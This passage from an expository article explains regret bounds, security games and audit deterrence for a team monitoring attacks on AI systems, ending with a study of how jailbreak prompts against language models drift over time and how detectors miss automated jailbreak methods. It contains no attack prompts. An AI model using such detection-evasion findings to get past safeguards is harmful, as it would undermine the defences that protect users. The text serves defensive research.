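That attacker is artificial, but Arora and colleagues also describe one who defeats EXP3, a widely used version of Hedge for bandit feedback. The attacker runs a copy of EXP3 and sets each family's loss equal to the copy's probability of inspecting that family. EXP3's probabilities then settle near equality, and with four families it loses at least a quarter of the harm, or 250 weeks' worth in 1,000. If the defender had kept to one family, the copy's probability of inspecting it would have fallen toward zero, and so would the loss there. At the learning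 rate behind the earlier bandit guarantee of 105, that defender would have lost only about 11 weeks' worth. An attacker can do this to any team whose algorithm and observations are public, though a sensible attacker would eventually notice that the copy was wrong about a defender who kept to one family.

### Holding an allocation for a block of rounds

Arora and colleagues obtain a positive result by assuming that attackers forget. An attacker with memory m responds only to the current choice and the m before it. The defender can then take an ordinary bandit algorithm and slow it down:

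1. Let the algorithm choose a family, and inspect that family for a block of τ rounds, where τ is greater than m.
2. Give the algorithm the average loss over the block as if it were the loss of one round, and let it choose again.

After the first m rounds of a block, everything the attacker remembers comes from that block. The attacks are then the ones that would have met a defender who had always inspected that family. Only the first m rounds differ, and they can add at most m to the regret per block. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, policy regret is at most

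τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks shrink the second term but increase the first, because the algorithm gets fewer chances to learn. When R(J) is of order √J, the best τ is of order T^(1/3) and policy regret is of order T^(2/3).

This is a weak guarantee for weekly decisions. With four families, 1,000 weeks and the same bandit guarantee as before, the regret bound is about 428 for a memory of one week, using blocks of seven weeks, and 686 for a memory of four weeks, using blocks of 17 weeks. For a memory of four rounds, the bound falls from about 69% of the number of rounds over 1,000 rounds to about 14.5% over 100,000. A team that knows the memory length m can also leave the first m rounds of each block out of the average, since the losses in those rounds mostly reflect its previous choice.

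Blocks also make it hard to use a forecast. In the weekly rotation, a team that stays on one family for 17 weeks catches about a quarter of the harm, however well it can predict the next week.

Arora and colleagues didn't know whether T^(2/3) was the best possible rate. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, showed that in most cases it is. They start with two families and bandit feedback, and charge the defender 1 for every switch. Both families' losses follow the same random walk, except that one is always lower by T^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for 1,000 rounds. A defender who stays on one family sees only the random walk and learns nothing about which is better. Finding out takes on the order of T^(2/3) switches, or 100 here. Never finding out also costs on the order of 100, because half the time the defender is on the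 wrong family. (The bound they prove is smaller, at T^(2/3)/40, and they allow the general level of losses to drift from round to round.)

The table gives the order of policy regret for each kind of attacker, ignoring logarithms, as these results left it.

| What the attacker can do | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the defender | √T | √T |
| Ignore the defender, who pays for each switch | √T | T^(2/3) |
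| Remember one earlier round | between √T and T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Remember two or more earlier rounds, up to a fixed number | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Remember everything | T | T |

A defender with full feedback can handle switching costs by seldom changing plans, but this is not enough against an attacker who remembers two rounds. The attacker's memory therefore increases regret more than switching costs do.

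Some newer algorithms combine memory with forecasts. *Optimistic Online Non-stochastic Control via FTRL* (2024) covers control problems, in which past actions affect the current state of a system, and gives a policy regret bound that shrinks as forecasts improve and always grows more slowly than T. In *Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence*, Abdullah (2026) treats the effects of earlier decisions as delayed feedback and obtains dynamic regret that stays constant under perfect forecasts. This result requires convex losses, but Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that losses against a reacting opponent generally aren't convex, because they depend on products of the players' strategies in successive rounds. Such algorithms are therefore more promising where past effort has a steady physical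 effect, such as wearing down a backlog, than where an opponent chooses a reply.

### What would count as a short memory?

For a monitoring team, bounded memory would mean that this month's attacks depend on what the team inspected recently and not on what it did last year. This is plausible for an attacker who keeps whatever worked last week and drops whatever failed. It is less plausible for a group that keeps notes, or for a community that posts working attacks on a forum, where newcomers can read about past defences.

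An attacker who remembers only one round can still be influenced by much older events if they remember their own move as well as the defender's. Somebody who chose ciphers in week 2 because of what the team did in week 1 can keep choosing them simply because they did so last week. Liu and colleagues prove that this can make regret grow in proportion to T even with a memory of one round. They assume instead that old events matter less and less. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probability of any action may differ between them only by a factor between 1 − γ^(L+1) and its reciprocal, for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.5 and nine rounds in common, earlier events can change a probability by only about 0.1%.

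*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) lets the attacker remember everything but limits the total size of their reactions to order √T, which is about 32 over 1,000 rounds before constants. An attacker who moves every attack whenever the defender shifts would soon exceed that limit. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) assumes that attackers react only after a delay and treats the delay as a limit on their memory, but an attacker who takes a month to react may still remember the first week. These are all modelling assumptions, and none of the papers measures how much real attackers remember.

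The guarantee also depends on whether attackers keep reacting in the same way. Nguyen-Tang and Arora study games with several steps per round and show that learning can be extremely slow if the attacker's response rule changes over time. They obtain policy regret of order √T if the rule is fixed, depends on a bounded number of the defender's past strategies, and gives similar responses to similar strategies. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) gets the same rate when the defender sees only part of the game, and extends it to attackers whose memory fades geometrically. The algorithm keeps one strategy for a stretch of rounds, and ends the stretch early if the data contradict its model of the attacker. Arora names defence against attackers who probe and adapt as an application. However, an attacker who switches families at a precise threshold,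 like the one in the two-family example, breaks the assumption that similar strategies get similar responses.

Ordinary regret is more informative if attackers adapt gradually. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) consider an opponent who also runs a low-regret algorithm, and whose choices change little if a few of the defender's recent moves change. Hedge and EXP3 both meet these conditions. A defender with low ordinary regret against such an opponent also has low policy regret.

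Without that condition, the two measures can disagree completely. In an example from the same paper, the defender's loss in each round depends on its previous two choices. If they were the same, it loses ½ by repeating that choice and nothing by switching. If they differed, it loses 1 whatever it does. A defender who holds one choice for 1,000 rounds loses about 500. Its policy regret is zero, but its ordinary regret is about 500, because in each round the other choice would have lost nothing given the choices already made. A defender who switches every round loses nearly 1,000 and has almost no ordinary regret. The paper concludes that no sequence of choices can do well on both measures, but this example doesn't establish that, because a defender who switches every second round loses about 500 and has low regret on both.

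### Losses that change only where the defender looked

Attackers who react can also make learning harder, as measured by ordinary regret. Bubeck and colleagues prove this with an attacker who changes only the family the defender has just inspected. Each family's loss is 0 or 1 and stays the same until the defender inspects that family, when the attacker resets it by flipping the family's coin. One family, chosen at random beforehand, has a coin that comes up 1 slightly less often than the others, about 48.4% of the time with four families and 1,000 rounds.

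It is natural for attackers to behave this way, since few people would change a trick that nobody has caught. The losses look stable because at most one changes each round. But the defender's latest observation of any family always predates that family's most recent coin flip. If the defender uses those observations as its forecast, it is wrong about half the time. To the defender, this is no different from an attacker who flips every coin every round, so regret of order √(KT) is unavoidable.

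The result concerns bounds that depend on V_1, the sum of the absolute changes in all the families' losses. Over 1,000 rounds, V_1 is about 500 here, but it would be about 2,000 if all four coins were flipped every round. An algorithm with regret of order √V_1 would therefore guarantee lower regret here, so no such algorithm can exist for adaptive attackers. The best possible order is √(K V_1), which Wei and Luo had already achieved.

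Bubeck and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret against oblivious attackers is of order K^(1/3) V_1^(1/3) T^(1/6), up to logarithmic factors and a term in K². When V_1 is about T, this becomes K^(1/3) √T, whereas an adaptive attacker can force regret of order √(KT). With 64 families, these are 4√T and 8√T. Both grow as √T, so the gap is in how regret depends on the number of families. Their other bound, which uses only the largest change in each round, holds against both oblivious and adaptive attackers.

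Zhang's proof for squared changes needs an oblivious attacker because one step replaces the family the defender just inspected with the probabilities it was drawn from. This step is valid only if the next losses don't depend on which family was drawn, and in Bubeck and colleagues' example they do. However, the example doesn't rule out the same bound for adaptive attackers, because its losses change by 0 or 1 and squaring those changes leaves them the same.

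### Attackers who leave and are replaced

*Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2018) considers a hospital that audits its staff's access to patient records. Many of the people who might misuse the records are temporary workers. They learn how strict the audits are, then leave, and their replacements start with no experience. A *k-adaptive* attacker reacts to everything within a window of about k rounds and then forgets it. An oblivious attacker has k = 0, and a fully adaptive one has no limit on k.

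*k-adaptive regret* compares the defender with the best strategy from a given set, played against a hypothetical attacker. This attacker acts as the real one did before the current window, but within the window it reacts to the alternative strategy as the real one would have. This measure falls between ordinary regret, which allows no reaction, and policy regret, which allows reactions from the first round.

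Blocki and colleagues show why this matters with the example of police at a tourist resort. Heavy inspection is worth 0.19 to the police if drivers speed and 0.7 if they don't, while light inspection is worth 0.2 and 1. Light inspection is better in both cases, so an algorithm with low ordinary regret eventually chooses it nearly always. Drivers who realise this will speed, and the police get 0.2. If the police instead commit to heavy inspection on a random fifth of days, speeding is no longer better for drivers than obeying. Blocki and colleagues assume that drivers then obey, which gives the police 0.94 on average.

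Tourists may not know the policy when they arrive. Suppose each stays for a week, obeys the limit on the first day, and then speeds unless they have seen heavy inspection. Inspecting heavily only on the first day gives the police an average payoff of 0.96, or 0.88 if the tourists also speed on the first day. An algorithm with low k-adaptive regret could learn this schedule without knowing what the drivers want. But the schedule works because all the tourists in the model arrive on the same day and none has talked to last week's visitors.

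Blocki and colleagues give an algorithm whose average k-adaptive regret goes to zero, but it has to track every strategy in the comparison. If inspection can depend on whether each of the last seven days was heavy or light, there are 128 possible histories and 2^128 strategies. They prove that when the defender doesn't see the attacker's actions, no efficient algorithm can compete with all such strategies unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve a large class of problems that most researchers consider intractable. This holds even for k = 0 and an oblivious attacker, and for k of 1 or more it holds even when the defender sees everything.

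The proof encodes a logic problem, satisfying as many clauses as possible, as an audit. Each history stands for a true-or-false variable, and the defender's action at that history sets its value. The attacker picks a clause at random and leads the defender through all the variables, and the defender scores only if the values it set satisfy the clause. A defender that did nearly as well as the best strategy would satisfy more than seven-eighths of the clauses. Guaranteeing this is known to be computationally hard, even when almost all the clauses can be satisfied together.

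A hospital comparing five audit schedules wouldn't face this difficulty, because the algorithm can easily keep track of five strategies. But the hospital would still need its staff to turn over, because Blocki and colleagues prove that no algorithm, however much computing power it has, can guarantee low regret in these games against a fully adaptive attacker.

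## Can the attacker's response itself be forecast?

An attacker who reacts to the defence may still be predictable. If an attacker shifts a few attacks each week towards whatever got through the week before, next week's attacks will be much like this week's. If an attacker instead studies the allocation and then strikes the weakest point, a defender who knows what the attacker wants can work out the response to any allocation in advance. Game theory has results for both cases, under different assumptions about the attacker.

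### When both sides learn by small steps

Suppose the attacker also divides effort among four families, changes the division a little each week, and gains exactly what the defender loses (a zero-sum game). Each entry of the loss vector then depends only on the attacker's shares that week. If the defender uses last week's loss vector as its forecast, the forecast is wrong only by as much as the attacker's shares have changed since. The attacker can forecast the defender in the same way.

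The proof behind the optimistic bound subtracts an amount each time the allocation moves, and most applications throw that amount away. Rakhlin and Sridharan keep it. With a fixed learning rate, their argument gives

R_T ≤ (ln K)/η + η Σ_t e_t² − (1/8η) Σ_t m_t²,

where e_t is the forecast's largest error in round t and m_t is the distance the defender's allocation has moved since the round before. The attacker's regret has a bound of the same form. But the defender's error is at most the attacker's move, and the attacker's error is at most the defender's move. Add the two bounds, and every move appears twice, once with weight η for the error it caused on the other side, and once with weight −1/(8η) for the side that made it. If η is at most 0.35, the negative weight is at least as large and only 2(ln K)/η remains. For four families that is about 8, however long the contest lasts. Two players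 using plain Hedge have a combined bound of 52.7 after 1,000 rounds, and it keeps growing.

In a zero-sum contest, the two sides' combined regret divided by T limits how far their average allocations can be from the best that each could have guaranteed. This gap shrinks like 1/T for two optimistic players, compared with 1/√T for two ordinary ones. Rakhlin and Sridharan's full algorithm has a slightly worse rate, (log T)/T, because it also protects a player whose opponent doesn't follow it. Against such an attacker, the defender's average regret is still of order (log T)/√T, and the defender doesn't need to know beforehand which kind of attacker it faces.

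The defender can benefit even if the attacker's algorithm isn't optimistic. If the attacker runs plain Hedge with a learning rate of 0.105, each entry of the loss vector changes by at most 0.026 a week. Over 1,000 weeks, the forecast error D_T is then below 1, and the defender's regret bound, with the best learning rate, falls from 26.3 to about 1.6.

Later work extended the idea to games with many players whose interests are not directly opposed. *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (Syrgkanis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) showed that if everyone uses such an algorithm, each player's regret is of order T^(1/4). *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, 2021) reduced this to order (log T)^4. Ignoring constants, the newer bound is smaller only beyond about 10^29 rounds, so the improvement is purely theoretical for a security team.

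The game may also change, for instance when a new filter makes one family of attacks less harmful. Jadbabaie and colleagues study zero-sum games whose payoffs drift or switch. Suppose the payoffs change only a few times and the defender knows an upper limit on the number of changes. If both players follow the method, they fall short of the best they could have guaranteed in each successive game by a total of at most order log T. If the attacker deviates from the method, the defender still has regret of order √(T log T) against any plan that switches as rarely as the payoffs do.

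Real attackers can break these conditions. The forecast works only if the loss vector reveals the attacker's shares. A large crowd of attackers might come close to meeting this condition, since the week's traffic would contain each family in roughly the right proportion. A single attacker who draws one of four families at random each week has steady shares, but last week's loss vector is then a bad forecast three weeks out of four. An attacker who moves everything whenever the cover shifts slightly, as in the earlier two-family example, doesn't take small steps. Many attackers also have goals that don't exactly match what the defender fears, which creates a separate danger.

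### A predictable defender can be steered

In one example, a team of four analysts chooses each week whether to put everybody on hidden instructions, everybody on ciphers, or two on each. Under the halving rule, as before, four analysts miss a sixteenth of a family's harm and two miss a quarter. An attacker sends one unit of harm a week through one of the two families but profits only from ciphers. The team can't know that the hidden instructions are decoys.

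If the attacker keeps to a fixed mixture and the team settles on the best plan against it, the attacker gets at most about 200 units of ciphers through in 1,000 weeks. The attacker can reach this total by sending ciphers just under 20% of the time, because the team then leaves them unguarded, or just under 80% of the time, because the team then splits evenly and a quarter of the ciphers get through.

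The attacker does better by changing over time. It sends decoys for 200 weeks and ciphers for the remaining 800. A team that always uses the plan with the best record stays on hidden instructions for the first 50 weeks of ciphers, so all of those ciphers get through. It then splits evenly for the other 750 weeks and misses a quarter of the ciphers. The attacker gets 237.5 units through, or about 230 if the team runs Hedge. The team that follows the best record still has no regret, because it misses 250 units including decoys, the same as the best fixed plan. Optimism based on last week's losses wouldn't help much, since it adds one week to a record of hundreds.

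Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners*, proved that this can happen to Hedge and to similar algorithms that mostly follow the best record. They also showed that a defender can protect itself by keeping *swap regret* low. Swap regret measures how much better the defender would have done by replacing one plan with another in exactly the weeks when it used the first. In the example, the team could have put everybody on ciphers in the 750 weeks when it split evenly, and would have missed 47 units instead of 187.5, so its swap regret is about 141. Against a defender with low swap regret, an attacker can gain at most negligibly more than it would by using the best fixed mixture. Algorithms with low swap regret exist, but their guarantees are weaker for a given number of rounds.

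This kind of steering requires that the attacker's gains differ from the defender's losses. In a zero-sum contest, low ordinary regret already keeps the defender's average loss near the lowest level the defender could guarantee.

### When the attacker sees the allocation first

A *Stackelberg game* has a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who sees it and responds. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a probability of covering each target, and the attacker knows these probabilities but not where the defender will be on a given day. Los Angeles International Airport has used this model to schedule patrols. For a monitoring team, the targets are attack families.

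Suppose two targets are worth 3 and 1 to both sides, and the defender can cover only one at a time. If it covers the first with probability p, it expects to lose 3(1 − p) from an attack on the first target and p from an attack on the second.

| Probability of covering the first target | Loss if the attack comes there | Loss if the attacker picks the better target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
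| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

At 0.75 both targets are equally attractive to the attacker, and the defender can't lose more than 0.75 on average whatever the attacker does. Suppose a forecaster predicts an attack on the first target. Covering that target fully would reduce the loss to zero if the forecast were right, but an attacker who saw the change would hit the second target and cause a loss of 1.

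Whether to follow the forecast depends on what share of attackers respond to the cover. If a fraction f will attack the first target regardless and the rest respond to the cover, fully covering that target loses 1 − f on average, which is less than 0.75 if f is above a quarter. A forecast of an attack on the smaller target is much less useful, because moving all cover there exposes the larger target. The move is worthwhile only if more than three quarters of attackers will attack the smaller target regardless.

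The defender may gain more by forecasting what attackers want. Unlike M_t, such a forecast predicts the attacker's reply to every allocation. Suppose an attacker values the two targets equally, perhaps without knowing what is behind them. If the defender covers the first with probability 0.51, the attacker will attack the second, and the expected loss will be 0.51 instead of 0.75. But a wrong forecast can lead to a large loss. If the attacker in fact values the first target three times as much as the second, they will attack the first and the expected loss will be 1.47.

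### Learning which attackers are out there

The attacker's preferences may be unknown and may differ from week to week. In *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015), the defender has a list of possible attacker types, each with known preferences, and an adversary chooses which type appears in each round.

With the two targets, a type that values them 3 and 1 changes target when p passes 0.75, and a type that values them equally changes at 0.5. Between these points the loss is linear in p, so one end of each interval is at least as good as any point inside it. The defender can therefore run Hedge over only six candidates: p = 0, p = 1, and the values just on either side of 0.5 and 0.75. Learning the week's type afterwards gives the defender full feedback, because it can calculate how that type would have replied to each candidate. Losses go up to 3, so Hedge's regret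 over 1,000 weeks is at most about 90, or 0.09 a week.

The number of candidate allocations grows rapidly with the number of targets and attacker types, but Hedge's regret depends only on the logarithm of that number. Balcan and colleagues obtained regret of order √T when the defender learns the attacker's type after each round, and T^(2/3) when it sees only which target was attacked. *Learning in Auctions* (Daskalakis and Syrgkanis, 2015) improved these bounds with an algorithm that adds randomly invented history to the real record and then uses the allocation that does best on the two combined. When the number of types is finite, the algorithm's regret doesn't depend on how many allocations are available.

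Later results mostly close the gap between √T and T^(2/3). According to a comparison by Chen and colleagues, Bernasconi and colleagues reached order √(T log T) with limited feedback in 2023, and Balcan and colleagues reached √T log T in 2025 in a model where the defender also receives information about the context. The older methods get T^(2/3) because they set aside rounds in each block of time purely for exploration and have to balance those rounds against exploitation.

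Chen and colleagues removed the remaining logarithm in August 2026 while also allowing the number of targets attacked to vary. This number, the *attack intensity*, can change the best allocation even if attackers' preferences stay the same. An attacker who strikes both targets causes an expected loss of 3(1 − p) + p, which is lowest when the first target is fully covered. If more than a third of attackers strike both, and the rest strike only the target that is better for them, covering the first target fully is better than setting p = 0.75.

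The method for limited feedback works because an allocation's total payoff is a weighted sum of the numbers of attackers of each type and intensity. With three types and two intensities there are six such numbers, so the payoffs of at most six well-chosen allocations determine the payoffs of all the others. The defender can therefore update an estimate for every candidate allocation using only the total payoff at the end of each round, without working out who attacked.

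These guarantees assume that the list of attacker types is accurate and that every attacker makes the best immediate reply to the current allocation. Attackers may choose which type to resemble based on past rounds, so the guarantees don't formally exclude an attacker who poses as another type. But regret treats the pose as fixed, even though a different allocation might have changed it, just as ordinary regret treats any reaction as fixed.

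### Advice about an attacker who may be bluffing

A team might also obtain a machine-learned prediction of the attacker's preferences that may be wrong. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who has such advice and faces an attacker whose own regret is low. The advice can be a table of the attacker's payoffs or a simulator that predicts their next move from the history.

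They judge advice by the commitment it leads to. The error is the difference between the defender's payoff from the allocation the advice recommends and its payoff from the best commitment, in each case after the attacker's best reply. Advice that the two targets are worth 6 and 2 to the attacker, when they are really worth 3 and 1, has zero error because both pairs of values lead to a cover of 0.75.

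Against some learning attackers, a defender without advice needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of its options to find a nearly best commitment. With a good simulator as advice, the number grows only polynomially, even counting the rounds used to query the simulator. The conditions on the simulator are strong: it must settle on best replies quickly and lead to nearly the right commitment.

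Without such assurances, the defender wants to get close to the best commitment when the advice is good and have low regret when it is bad. Handina and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee both in every game against every low-regret attacker, because an attacker can act as if they had different preferences.

In the two-target example, the defender is advised that the attacker values both targets equally, so it covers the first with probability 0.51 and expects the attack on the second. The attacker hits the first target instead, and the defender loses 1.47 a week. The advice may have been wrong and this attacker prefers the first target, or the advice may have been right and the attacker is bluffing to make the defender abandon its plan. Abandoning the plan loses the benefit of the advice if it was right, but keeping the plan adds 1.47 to the defender's regret every week if the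 advice was wrong, because full cover of the first target would have lost nothing.

An attacker who values both targets equally loses only 0.02 a week by bluffing, which means hitting the target with slightly more cover. They could do this for 900 weeks and have a regret of 18, which is below Hedge's guarantee of 18.6 for two options over 1,000 weeks. So we can't infer what an attacker wants just from their having low regret over the whole period.

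The theorem concerns the worst-case game and attacker, and it holds even when the advice is exactly right and the game is well behaved, meaning that there is a single best commitment and each reply that is best for some allocation is best for a reasonably large set of them. Under the theorem, the attacker can behave oddly for long stretches as long as total regret grows more slowly than T.

Handina and colleagues show that the defender can do more if the attacker also has low regret within every sufficiently long window, because the attacker can then bluff only briefly. When each side has two options, the defender can test the advice directly. To check a recommended cover of 0.75, it holds cover at 0.74 until the attacker settles on a target, then does the same at 0.76. If the attacker settles on different targets, it switches somewhere between the two levels, so the advice is about right.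 Otherwise, the defender returns to an ordinary learning algorithm. The test takes up only a small share of the rounds.

Advice is much harder to check in larger games. In some of them, the number of rounds needed to confirm it is on the order of the window length times the defender's number of options times the attacker's. Finding the best commitment without advice takes as many rounds, so the advice saves no time if a team must fully verify it before using it. If the attacker settles in four weeks and each side has nine options, confirming the advice takes 324 weeks, ignoring constant factors.

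A less ambitious method can still use the advice. The defender runs a learning algorithm for one window, then follows the advice for one window. If the advice did better by a large enough margin, the defender commits to it. If not, the trial may have changed the attacker's behaviour, so the defender runs the learning algorithm for another window and compares again before making a final choice. Handina and colleagues prove that the result is at least as good for the defender as some *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a long-run pattern of play in which neither side would gain by switching to a fixed option, up to the regret that the attacker tolerates. In some cases it is strictly better.

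That guarantee is modest, since a game may have many such patterns and the defender may match one of the worse ones. The final choice is also permanent, so a team whose attackers change would need to repeat the trial. The theorem doesn't cover what the team would lose by repeating it or what attackers would learn from the repetitions.

Handina and colleagues tried the method in a simulation of rangers and ivory poachers. They used tracking data for 32 elephants from one season of 2011 to build a map of nine cells, with six elephants in one cell, one in each of two others and none elsewhere. If the ranger and poacher meet in a cell, the ranger gains the number of elephants there and the poacher loses 2. If the poacher strikes a cell where the ranger is absent, the ranger loses the number of elephants in that cell.

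The best commitment covers the large herd 13 times in 19 and each single elephant 3 times in 19. A poacher then expects 0.53 from any of the three cells. The ranger gains 2.2 on average if the poacher chooses the herd and loses 0.7 if the poacher chooses a single elephant. In practice the ranger would therefore cover the herd very slightly less, to make it the poacher's best choice. The bad advice in the experiment was to guard the herd all the time. Every poacher then goes to a single elephant, and the ranger loses 1 each round.

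In the simulation, the method benefited from the correct advice and fell back on ordinary learning when the advice was bad. The researchers also tested random advice and advice that switched between good and bad partway through. The simulated poachers had low swap regret by design, so the experiment is evidence that the method works when its assumptions about attackers hold, but not that real poachers satisfy them.

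### A more accurate forecast can do worse

A forecast may be about something the attacker doesn't control, such as where the elephants are or which systems hold valuable data this month. Attackers can't make such a forecast wrong by changing their behavior, but they can exploit its errors. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who commits to an allocation based on a forecast of the state of the world, and attackers who know the true state and respond to the allocation.

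Usually a team trains a forecasting model to be accurate and then computes the best allocation from its output. Handina and colleagues show that a forecast can be less accurate by every reasonable measure and still lead to a better result. In their example, the middle one of nine cells is worth 3, six cells are worth 1 and two are worth nothing. One forecast values every cell at 1, which is off by 2 in the middle and by 1 in each of the two worthless cells. The defender then spreads its effort evenly and the attacker hits the middle, for an expected loss of 2.33. The other forecast values the middle at 9 and every other cell at 0. Its errors are far larger, but it leads the defender to put more than half its effort on the middle, and the attacker can then take at most 1 elsewhere.

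The less accurate forecast does better because it exaggerates the one fact that matters. An attacker looks for the defender's most damaging mistake, whereas a standard accuracy score averages over all mistakes. The earlier method for combining forecasters weights them by squared error, so it would give more weight to the first forecast here.

Handina and colleagues also construct a game in which a player does better with a false forecast than with the truth. The player plans as though both sides moved at once, and a false belief can then have the same effect as a commitment, leading the opponent to respond in a way that favours the player. A defender who knows the true state and computes the best commitment for it can't gain from a false forecast, because no other allocation would do better.

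Small errors matter most near the boundaries where the attacker switches targets. For a class of games with N options on each side, Handina and colleagues prove that at least 48% of allocations lie within 1/(2N) of such a boundary when N is nine, and at least about 50% when N is a hundred. A slight change in the forecast can therefore often send the attacker to a different target, though this hurts the defender only if the new target matters more to them.

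To fix this, they train the forecasting model using the defender's payoff. One version trains for accuracy but keeps an updated model only if it improves the payoff on held-out data. Another adjusts the model by calculating how a small change in the forecast would alter the allocation and the payoff, which works as long as the attacker's target stays the same. A hybrid alternates between training for accuracy, which can move the allocation across the boundaries where that target changes, and training for payoff. It also uses the held-out check.

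They compared these methods in two simulated security games, one based on 15 elephants in Etosha National Park in Namibia and the other on passenger numbers at 123 subway stations in Manhattan. Payoffs closer to zero are better for the defender.

| Training method | Park: payoff | Park: forecast error | Subway: payoff | Subway: forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.83 | 0.11 | −13.6 | 0.41 |
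| Accuracy, with check on payoff | −0.79 | 0.12 | −13.2 | 0.56 |
| Payoff | −0.40 | 0.43 | −12.8 | 1.10 |
| Hybrid | −0.17 | 0.46 | −12.6 | 0.74 |

The hybrid cut the park's loss by 79%, though its forecast error was four times as large, but it cut the loss in the subway game by only 8%. Training for payoff alone was unreliable in the park, where its results varied between runs by more than their average. The comparison also favours the new methods because the simulated attackers replied exactly as the training assumed. If a team's model of its attackers is wrong, training for payoff will fit the forecast to that mistake, while the mistake would not affect the accuracy of a forecast of the state of the world.

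### Setting inspection rates that deter

If attackers fear being caught, a defender can choose inspection rates that change their behavior. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an agency that pays benefits based on what applicants report about themselves and can audit only some applicants. A monitoring team has a similar problem if users can get lighter filters by claiming to be security researchers.

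The agency announces how likely it is to audit each kind of claim. Applicants then lie or tell the truth, whichever pays better, and if several outcomes are possible, the agency assumes the worst for itself. In one of Das and colleagues' examples, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An audit costs 1, and the penalty for being caught falsely claiming the higher payment is 4. If the agency audits a fraction p of the higher claims, lying pays 2 − 4p on average and honesty pays 1, so the lower group lies when p is below a quarter.

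The agency's payoff per applicant jumps from about 0.25 to about 1.875 as the inspection rate rises past a quarter. At exactly a quarter, applicants are indifferent, and the agency's worst-case payoff is still 0.25. No rate is exactly best, because the agency can always get closer to 1.875 by choosing a rate slightly nearer to a quarter, as long as it stays above it. A team that sets its inspection rate exactly at the calculated threshold could therefore lose nearly all the benefit.

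The threshold depends on the payments and the penalty but not on how many applicants belong to each group. The agency needs a forecast of the population only to decide whether deterrence is worth its cost. With these numbers, deterrence is worth the cost unless more than 94% of applicants really qualify for the higher payment. Above that share, the agency does better by auditing nobody.

Das and colleagues use this to handle an unknown population that changes every round. With m kinds of claim, the agency needs to consider only about 2m² sets of audit rates, each placed just to one side of a threshold, and can use a bandit algorithm to learn which to choose. For n applicants, regret is of order n√(T m² log m), even though the agency sees only its total payoff in each round.

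They also find that the agency would not gain by waiting to see the week's claims before it sets the rates, provided that the penalty rises proportionally no faster than the payment and no single applicant can noticeably change the overall mix of claims. If the agency has a fixed audit budget, however, that budget must be large enough. In the example, if it can audit at most a quarter of all applicants, everybody claiming the higher payment is a possible outcome under any audit rule within that limit.

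All of this requires a penalty at least as large as the gain from lying. An attacker who can replace a lost account within a minute loses almost nothing by being caught, and no inspection rate below 100% will deter them if the attack is worth more than the account.

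## Are real attacks predictable enough for a forecast to help?

With full feedback, even a rough forecast improves on plain Hedge's regret bound, provided its largest error in a typical week is below 0.5, where 1 is the most harm possible in a week. Most of the attacks on AI systems that researchers have counted resemble earlier ones closely enough for a forecast to meet that standard, but existing defences already tend to stop these attacks. Attackers who study a particular system before they strike leave far fewer records, and the limited evidence suggests that they are much harder to forecast.

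### Jailbreaks in 2023

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. With the detector set to wrongly flag one harmless request in a thousand, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

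Over the whole period, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks, and weekly retraining cut this to 0.3%. Retraining on the detector's own guesses about the past week's prompts (self-training) worked as well as retraining on correct labels. Self-training can work only if each week's jailbreaks look enough like earlier ones for last week's detector to recognise them, so its success is evidence that these jailbreaks changed slowly.

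Self-training worked less well when the detector began with one week of labelled data instead of a month. The detector could no longer keep false alarms down to one in a thousand. At three in a thousand, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly self-training and 95.5% with self-training every two months, which is no better than never retraining. When retrained on correct labels, it caught at least 99.6% on either schedule.

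Piet and colleagues also tried two automated attack methods that were absent from the dataset. The self-trained detector caught only 10% of the prompts that got a harmful answer with one method and 14% with the other. A separate monitor, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also unlocks other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. On the main dataset, though, this monitor missed more jailbreaks and raised more false alarms than the self-trained detector.

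About 3,000 of the dataset's jailbreaks are simulated, so their dates don't record when real attacks happened. They come from 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks at random. On average, half the draws represented novices, who favour prompts with the most total votes, and half represented experienced users, who favour prompts whose votes are growing fastest. Each prompt therefore appears an average of about 40 times, attached to different harmful requests, and most of the "new" jailbreaks in a given week use prompts the detector has already processed.

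Counting votes cumulatively also makes the data somewhat smoother. If a prompt collects 100 votes in a month and everybody then stops using it, it keeps those votes, and novices in the simulation keep choosing it. But Piet and colleagues also treated each prompt as new on the day its votes peaked and discarded its earlier history, so prompts probably arrive more abruptly in the data than they did in reality. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

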